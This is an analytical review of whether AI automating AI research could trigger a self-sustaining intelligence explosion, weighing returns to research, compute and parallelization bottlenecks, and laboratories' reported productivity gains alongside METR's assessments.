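Suppose, with invented numbers, that people find 100 AI improvements a year out of 1,000 possible ones, and that AI can find the easiest 300. A huge number of AI systems might find all 300 in a month, which is three years of progress at the old rate. People would then have to find the harder ones at roughly their old pace, so there would be one jump and no explosion, unless the first 300 improvements made AI able to find harder ones. In that case another burst would follow, and the bursts could continue.

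A measurement of r during that first month would be very high, because efficiency rose a great deal with little human effort, but it would be almost no help in predicting the following year. A burst of AI discoveries is therefore much better evidence of a self-sustaining loop if the resulting AI can solve problems that earlier AI could not.

### Measurements that would settle it

Better data on efficiency would help most. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and efficiency returns were above one in 56% of them. In that model, an explosion also requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth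 and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

If research effort grows 2.4-fold a year, an r of 0.8 means efficiency roughly doubles each year, and an r of 1.2 means it rises 2.8-fold. Price data give a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold, which is too wide to tell the two apart. AI companies could narrow it by reporting how much compute their models need to complete a fixed set of research tasks. Unlike prices, these figures would separate better software from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. The companies would also need to report the research effort behind the gains, including work by AI and spending on data.

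A laboratory could also measure λ and β separately, with compute held fixed. It could estimate λ by giving similar projects different amounts of AI labour and comparing their speeds. It could estimate β by keeping the labour on some projects constant and recording how much progress slows as efficiency rises. If doubling labour makes progress 60% faster and doubling efficiency makes it 25% slower, doubling both makes progress 20% faster, and r is about 1.6. If doubling labour instead makes progress only 20% faster and doubling efficiency makes it 40% slower, doubling both makes progress 28% slower, and r is about 0.4.

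Results like these would be clear, but if r were close to one, it could be hard to tell for a long time whether it was above or below. Under Forethought's assumption about parallel work, a loop with an r of 0.95 would take only about 10% longer than one with an r of 1.05 to double efficiency ten times, a thousandfold increase.

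## What could hold back AI research even if AI does most of it?

The condition r > 1 treats labour as the only input to research, one that AI can supply in any quantity by running more copies of itself. Research also needs chips for experiments, some work that AI may be unable to do, and time for results to come in. A shortage of any of these could stop extra AI labour from producing extra progress, even if plenty of good ideas are left to find.

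### Compute for experiments

AI researchers find out what works mostly by training models and testing them. If a laboratory suddenly had a million AI researchers and the same chips as before, they could think up any number of experiments but would have to queue to run them. How badly this slowed them would depend on how far careful thought can replace experiments. Economists usually describe such a trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

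Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and α is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). When ρ is below zero, labour and compute are complements, and a laboratory that adds labour without adding compute can speed up software progress only up to a limit.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example with ρ = −0.2 and equal weights. Set K to 1. As L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, and Y approaches 0.5^(−5), which is 32. Research on fixed chips could then never go more than 32 times as fast as today, however many AI researchers the laboratory ran. The ceiling depends heavily on ρ:

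| Research labour, compared with today | Speed-up at ρ = −0.4 | Speed-up at ρ = −0.2 | Speed-up at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Without limit | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

The value of −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing that Epoch AI has used to argue that an explosion would soon end. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100.

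Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI research and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The studies compare workplaces where the ratio of workers to machines varies about twofold, so they are a poor guide to a millionfold change. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of having more capable ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Most importantly, if better methods halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, so the input that the formula holds fixed actually grows.

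A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that better methods don't make those more plentiful because the largest models keep growing too. But over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips. Software progress didn't slow, even though the number of such experiments anyone could run fell. This is good evidence against a hard limit but weaker evidence against a soft one, since laboratories were also hiring quickly.

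Forethought concludes that compute would probably not slow an explosion much until its late stages. This seems a little optimistic even on its own numbers. With 1,000 times as much labour, research at ρ = −0.2 goes 10 times as fast instead of 32, so limited compute has already removed two thirds of the speed-up. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year from software alone.

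Limited compute can also prevent an intelligence explosion without putting a ceiling on the speed of research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill set ρ to zero, which removes the ceiling, but give compute about two thirds of the weight. Ten times as much labour then makes research only 2.2 times as fast. This cuts the effective returns to research roughly threefold, to below one, the threshold for an explosion. But if the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as Forethought expects, most of that reduction disappears.

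### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to directly measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. A laboratory that can easily replace researchers with compute should buy much more compute when compute becomes cheap relative to wages. They compiled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and analysed them in two ways.

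With compute measured in arithmetic operations, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, which means that a laboratory uses about six times as much compute per employee when the price of compute relative to wages halves. The estimate was high because compute had become far cheaper relative to wages and laboratories had responded by using much more of it per employee. If that estimate is right, labour and compute are good substitutes, and limited compute would not put a ceiling on research.

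Counting experiments near the size of each laboratory's largest models gives an elasticity of −0.10. Theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero means that researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportion. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages because the largest models had grown so much. The laboratories shifted their spending towards compute anyway, as they would if they could not do without the experiments. Under the other definition, the same shift looks like a response to experiments becoming cheaper.

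In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below one all but rules out an explosion if the supply of chips is fixed. The growth rate could keep rising only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Laboratories rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was different but constant, the error would do no harm, but if it changed, the second result could be badly distorted, because the assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never varied. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development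 compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. That would make research compute nine times training compute rather than a third of it, though the two sources probably draw the line between research and training differently.

A laboratory could get a much better estimate of how much compute limits its research by giving its teams random amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to reduce the cost of this experiment, or asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone helped nearly as much as doubling both, limited compute for experiments would do little to slow research.

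Competition for chips could slow AI research further. A single laboratory can buy more chips when it runs short, but if AI labour makes experiments more valuable to all laboratories at once, they bid up the price. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) models the supply of compute as X = κp^η, where p is the price, κ is the scale of the infrastructure and η is the elasticity of supply. If η is 1, doubling the industry's compute doubles the price, so its total bill quadruples. If η is 0.5, the price quadruples and the bill rises eightfold. New factories raise κ over several years, which is too late for a research loop that speeds up within months.

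### Methods that pay off only at large scale

The scale-dependent methods from the previous section, which save more compute in bigger training runs, may explain much of the past growth in efficiency. An earlier analysis estimated that better methods made language-model pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular inventions. Together, all the inventions they tested reduced the compute needed at small scale by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the savings partly overlapped.

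Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. The main change was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, to Transformers, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. A Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this widening gap to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that even early Transformers would have had a 352-fold advantage at that scale. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text multiplied the gain by another 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold total gain they reconstructed.

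A toy model shows what this could do to the research loop:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is the model's ability, A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing. If the laboratory then doubles T to 200, C quadruples to 40,000, because the extra compute also lets it benefit more from the methods it already had. An analyst would credit one doubling to extra compute and the other to better methods, even though nobody had invented anything new. If the number of chips were fixed, better methods would stop improving AI once A reached T.

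Real methods are unlikely to be this extreme. A laboratory that stopped adding chips would still have a very large cluster, and a new invention as good as the Transformer would bring gains there immediately. The laboratory would lose only the further gains its old inventions would have brought as the cluster grew. That could still be a big loss, since Gundlach and colleagues found just two large scale-dependent changes in eleven years.

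New algorithmic improvements may also be hard to find without many large experiments. An improvement that transforms large models can do little for small ones, and might even make them worse. AIs doing research with little compute would have to rely on small experiments, which would be least useful for finding these improvements. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, says a crux of the debate is whether key improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

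The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that an earlier version of the study extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of compute. Nobody has spent years tuning large LSTMs, so they might scale better than these tests suggest. The study also left out improvements in training data. Epoch AI points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

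Even so, the study shows how much measured efficiency growth depends on the baseline. In one example, a series of ever-larger modern models becomes 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient when compared with an ordinary Transformer. A fairer test would keep the size of training runs fixed for a year or two. If new methods kept cutting the compute needed for a given ability about as fast as before, this constraint would be weak.

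### Tasks that only people can do

AI might do some research tasks very well and others not at all. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, how much work each unit of compute does on those tasks. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough, because extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

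If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go. In the model, even unlimited AI labour can make research at most (1−a)^(−1/(1−σ)) times as fast as people could alone, where a is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the ceiling is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90% of them. If σ is zero, so that extra work on one task never makes up for too little on another, the ceilings are 2 and 10.

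If AI becomes more capable but the amount of AI labour doesn't grow, the laboratory has to spread the same labour over more tasks. This may help for a while, but a fixed workforce can't keep up as ideas get steadily harder to find.

Tadepalli uses separate versions of r for efficiency and capability, and both have to exceed one. For efficiency, the central estimate is the 1.07 in the previous section. For capability, r is the number of times the human ceiling doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Tadepalli estimates this from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Judging by the lengths of METR's own tasks, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work left to people. After removing the horizon growth that came from extra compute, the estimate is 3.45, so each doubling of research effort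 raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

The uncertainty around both estimates is large. Tadepalli's simulations drew each input at random from a plausible range:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Capability and efficiency both improve fast enough for an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

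Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The ranges are meant to cover the published evidence, and the data are noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research. A more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely limit, since it had the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months would raise the capability estimate to a little over 4 if nothing else changed.

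However, the capability estimate may be too high. If compute keeps growing at its recent rate, the same inputs imply that the share of research that only people can do shrinks about 12-fold a year. If people had to do half the work one January, they would have to do only 4% of it the next. Tasks can also be hard for AI for reasons other than length. For example, an experienced researcher might take only ten minutes to decide whether to believe a surprising result. METR's tasks are also mostly about software. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI automates each, but has published only totals. Yearly figures for each kind of task would show whether the human share is falling at close to 12-fold a year.

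The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so a shortage of experiments could still stop the loop in some of the simulations that explode. On the other hand, AI never automates research completely in the model, so it can't show what would happen if AI took over the last human tasks.

### Work that cannot be split up

Two factories make twice as many robots as one, but two research teams can end up making the same discovery. Jones's equation allows for this duplication, but it assumes that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage, however many there already are. If each doubling adds 23%, a million times as many researchers make progress about 63 times as fast, and a trillion times as many make it about 4,000 times as fast.

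Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools. They would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean whatever lets researchers divide work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. One example is the software Anthropic has built to coordinate teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is limited by the number of researchers or by this technology, whichever is scarcer.

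Better technology raises the limit, so what matters is how quickly it improves:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens once AI does all the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | An explosion occurs under the same conditions as in the usual models |
| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than technology as a whole | An explosion still occurs, but takes longer |
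| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Growth may become faster but does not keep accelerating |

Many steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side but may not make any single one finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and keep up with each other's results. AI systems should be better at this than people, because new copies start with everything the old ones know and can read every experiment log. Trammell expects that switching to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to share biases, so a thousand of them may have fewer different ideas than a thousand people.

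Past estimates of r are little help in judging how much difficulty coordinating researchers could slow AI research. Trammell thinks the limit has usually been the number of researchers rather than the ability to coordinate them, so this difficulty would hardly show in historical data. It would also restrain only growth in the number of researchers. Progress can still speed up without more of them if each AI researcher becomes more intelligent.

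Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently. Each team would have the same fixed period, because over a longer one the easy improvements would run out, and that slowdown would look much like the effect of adding too many agents. As an invented example, suppose 10 agents save 10% of the training cost in a week, 100 agents save 18% and 1,000 agents save 19%. The limit on useful team size would be somewhere around 100 agents. If better coordination tools then let 1,000 agents save 30%, the limit would have risen. It would do little to slow research if such tools kept raising it as fast as laboratories could add agents. Because NanoGPT is quick to train, the experiment might make research on the largest models look easier to divide among agents than it is.

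### The time each round takes

Even a laboratory with enough chips and perfectly organised AI researchers would have to wait for each new model to be ready before it could improve the next. Ord's proof about a minimum time per round, described earlier, is part of a more general result that AI ability can reach infinity in a finite time only if two conditions hold. The rounds must get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit before some date, and the improvements must add up without limit.

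If each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's model, infinitely many rounds finish within a finite time. If the nth round instead takes 12/n months, so that the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, the rounds still shrink towards zero, but too slowly for this to happen. The first ten take almost three years, the first million take about 14 years, and there is no date by which infinitely many have finished. AI ability would therefore stay finite on every date, even if each round multiplied it by an enormous number.

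This result rules out very little of what people worry about. If every round takes three months and adds the square of the current level of ability, a level of 1 rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million after 15 months. Ability never becomes infinite, but that would make little difference to people living through it. Standard equations treat improvement as continuous, so under the same rule ability would reach infinity on a definite date. Ord regards faster-than-exponential growth that never reaches infinity as the normal result once a model includes the length of the rounds.

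The length of a round matters more as a speed limit. If each round makes AI 1.5 times as efficient, six-month rounds give 2.25-fold growth a year, while one-month rounds give about 130-fold growth. Estimating the limit therefore requires finding out whether the minimum time for the most important steps is closer to a month or to half a year. Ord particularly wants laboratories to report how long pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it take. If these times kept falling while each round brought as much improvement as before, round length would still be only a weak limit on progress. The laboratories would probably be close to the minimum if the times stopped falling even as AI took over more of the work.

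## Is AI already speeding up AI research enough to sustain itself?

AI can speed up research a great deal without making progress self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much each gain in AI ability would have to raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself, and compared the result with what Anthropic's researchers report about their own work.

### The 15% threshold

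The calculation multiplies three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above one:

returns to research × rise in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at about 1, because efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, or 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase. They assume a better method raises the score as much as the compute it saves would, so they set the last number at 6.5.

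The remaining number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more index point must raise research effort by about 15%. (This is a logarithmic rate, as in the revenue calculation for the money loop, and equals an ordinary increase of 17%.) Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

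Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from a different model, Mythos Preview. If that gain is spread evenly over the 16 points, each point adds (ln 4)/16, or about 9%. The loop's strength is then 0.09 × 6.5, or a little under 0.6. That is below the threshold of 1, so progress would slow if staff and compute stopped growing. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make research nearly 12 times as productive.

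Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate, and it applies only to labour. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

But the threshold could also be too high. Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold a year. If so, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so the reported 9% would be enough.

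An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 17%, just over the threshold. So the calculation is fair evidence that the loop did not sustain itself on average from early 2025 to spring 2026, but weak evidence about the newest models.

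A laboratory's spending gives a rough check on whether it has reached the threshold. Older data suggest that one index point is worth about as much to a laboratory as running 15–30% more copies of its AI. If AI labour's effect on research matches its share of the research budget, a laboratory would have to spend at least half of that budget on running AI to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues have no figures for this share but think it is still low.

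### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most on this question. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a staff survey, code output and several tests of research skill. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a later Anthropic figure for work that AI does largely alone. The OpenAI figure below comes from the company's July launch of GPT-5.6. The Google figures come from Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) and The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

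| Date in 2026 | Laboratory | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | The median of 130 research staff estimated about four times as much output with AI |
| May | Anthropic | AI wrote over 80% of new code, up from a few per cent before February 2025 |
| April–June | Anthropic | The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024 |
| July | OpenAI | The share of research compute that runs AI for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months |
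| August | Anthropic | AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March |
| October | Google DeepMind | AI had not significantly sped up its progress, though it wrote most production code |
| November | Google DeepMind | A senior executive called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains |

Most of these figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than useful results. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In an online discussion of an analysis by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, one reader points out that if engineers once spent half their time on work other than coding, and needed the two in fixed proportion, even instant coding could only double their output of code. An eightfold rise means that code can partly replace the other work, or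 that much of the extra code is less valuable than the old code.

OpenAI's share of compute grew 100-fold, so it must have started at 1% or less. The growth figure also measures what OpenAI puts into research, not what it gets out. It is still harder to dismiss than a survey, because chips that run coding agents cannot run experiments at the same time.

Google's two statements are hard to reconcile. In October, its internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google credited the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the executive who spoke in November, could still be right that AI contributed a lot, if progress would have slowed without it. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and a loop below the threshold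 would produce a steady trend while compute and staff grow.

Anthropic's most informative tests give each new model the same task. In one, each model has to speed up the code for training a small AI as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of these speed-ups depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs would not speed up 52-fold.

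Another test, by Anthropic, measured research judgement using 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step, and another AI judged whether the model's step or the person's was better. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Models can evidently help correct a researcher's wrong turns, but a laboratory would not yet gain by letting them choose every step.

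### Surveys and controlled trials

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks from their own projects. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by about 20% (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

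If Anthropic's staff overestimated their gain by the same factor, about 1.5, the fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold and the 9% about 6%. There is no strong reason to expect the same factor, since models have improved greatly since that trial and the work is different. METR had trouble repeating the trial because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. Leaving those tasks out probably makes AI look less useful than it is.

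Technical workers in a METR survey published in May 2026 reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, well below Anthropic's fourfold. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. These surveys are better evidence that there is a gain than of how large it is. Anthropic itself expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

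Even an exact figure for researchers' productivity would not show how much faster AI is improving. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times what it observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. The gap between the two estimates depends mostly on how much limited compute and tasks that need people slow research down.

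### A faster trend can have several causes

METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

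| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's version of the capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI caused a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Outsiders cannot check the guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

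METR's other evidence of acceleration is that the time horizons of public models, which used to double every seven months, have lately doubled roughly every four. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks that take people about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks that take people 12 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

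Neither trend isolates the effect of the research loop, because laboratories were also adding compute and staff. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold. By the slope used above, the index rises about 16 points a year. That rate would double if methods alone sped up to 36-fold a year, if compute alone sped up to 48-fold, or if both grew 12-fold. An analyst who saw only the index could not tell these cases apart. Even if methods did improve faster, the cause might be new staff, whose numbers at leading laboratories have been growing twofold to threefold a year.

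A similar acceleration happened before AI could do much research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. People found those methods, so the best score can rise nearly twice as fast without AI speeding up AI research.

Mythos Preview's size may also explain part of the recent jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an online analysis of the model, suggests that it belongs to a larger class than its predecessors. If so, progress could slow again once compute returns to its usual trend. The measured speedup also depends heavily on the starting point. Anthropic's index sped up 1.86-fold if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6, one release later.

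It still seems likely that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, since the code data, the staff surveys and METR's private evidence all agree on the direction. But a lasting doubling of speed isn't self-sustaining acceleration, which requires the speed to keep rising, and one year of data is too little to show whether it will.

### Spurts on tasks that are easy to check

AI could bring only a burst of progress if the part of the work it improves soon becomes a small share of the total. In the earlier example, a training process has two steps that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one. At first, making that step 1% more efficient makes the whole process 0.5% more efficient. Once AI has made the step ten times as efficient, the step accounts for only 9% of the remaining compute, and another 1% improvement in it makes the whole process only 0.09% more efficient. The research loop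 could therefore start well above the threshold and fall below it while AI was still finding improvements quickly.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as when making an existing model run faster. They expect it to help less with new model designs, which researchers can only test properly by training a model. Results from METR's latest tasks fit this pattern. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

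Favaro and Clark doubt that this would hold AI back for long. They argue that inventions like the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well. They also report that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, though another copy of Claude judged the successes, which could inflate the figure. If AI's judgement improves that quickly, a burst of progress on easy tasks could lead straight into one on harder tasks. Useful designs from a repeat of METR's test would be better evidence of this than another record on a coding benchmark.

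### Gains that stay narrow

The research loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. AI could do that without getting much better at running a hospital or managing a building site, in which case progress might accelerate in laboratories with little effect on the wider economy.

Cunningham and colleagues add a term that measures how the effect of efficiency on wider abilities changes as efficiency rises. Suppose the research loop has a total elasticity of 1.2, so efficiency keeps speeding up. If every 1% rise in efficiency weakens its effect on wider abilities by 0.3%, the total elasticity for those abilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so they would keep improving but at a falling rate. This could happen if better methods were enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, while other skills needed data that nobody had collected.

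AI already seems to perform worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimated length of tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If these ratios stayed constant, they would matter little for the feedback loop, because both measures would grow at the same rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts, which is a better reason to doubt that benchmark gains carry over fully to real work.

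Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. This is weak evidence that AI progress is narrow, because firms can take years to adopt a tool that already works. Narrow progress could also lead to broad progress. For instance, an AI used only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn a new job from a few examples.

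### What researchers and forecasters expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories. The laboratory researchers see more of the evidence, but they work for companies that benefit from belief in explosive growth. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews are weak evidence of what the whole field thinks.

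In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. If Anthropic's index is a good guide, the company's growth rate had already nearly doubled by October 2026, although the rate for all developers had increased by a factor of only 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

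In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Such extrapolations assume that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than earlier ones. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that AI's failures on METR's open-ended tasks were not surprising.

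Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, judge that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't an independent estimate.

### What laboratories could publish

Laboratories already hold most of the missing data. The most direct test would randomly assign teams the newest model or an older one, give them the same compute, and compare how much they improved real training methods. If the models were only one index point apart, the difference in results would be too small to detect reliably. If they were five points apart, the teams with the newer model would be about 2.2 times as productive if the loop were at the 15% threshold, and about 1.5 times as productive at 9% a point.

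*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. They include how researchers spend their time, how companies divide compute, and what share of research spending goes on capital instead of labour. Some would help measure the feedback loop, and others would help check whether people can still oversee it. The table combines several of these measures with requests from Cunningham and colleagues.

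| Data | Result that would show the brakes failing |
|---|---|
| Research output with newer and older models, compute held equal | A gain of 15% or more per index point, release after release |
| Yearly growth in efficiency, staff, compute for experiments and AI labour | Efficiency speeds up while staff and compute grow no faster than before |
| Share of research spending that goes on running AI | It passes half, and each extra dollar still buys as much progress |
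| Share of technical advances that AI found, by type | AI finds new model designs and training methods as well as faster code |
| Researchers' time spent on directing and checking AI | It falls while progress speeds up and errors do not increase |

No single row would be enough. For example, a laboratory might spend more than half its research budget on AI because managers overrate it, so spending needs to be read alongside a measure of progress.

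Anthropic and OpenAI already report some of these figures, including productivity and the use of coding agents, but neither has said what level would lead it to limit automation, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Competition discourages fuller disclosure, as Anthropic's redactions show. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting systems, possibly using industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide the fact that a single laboratory had crossed the threshold.

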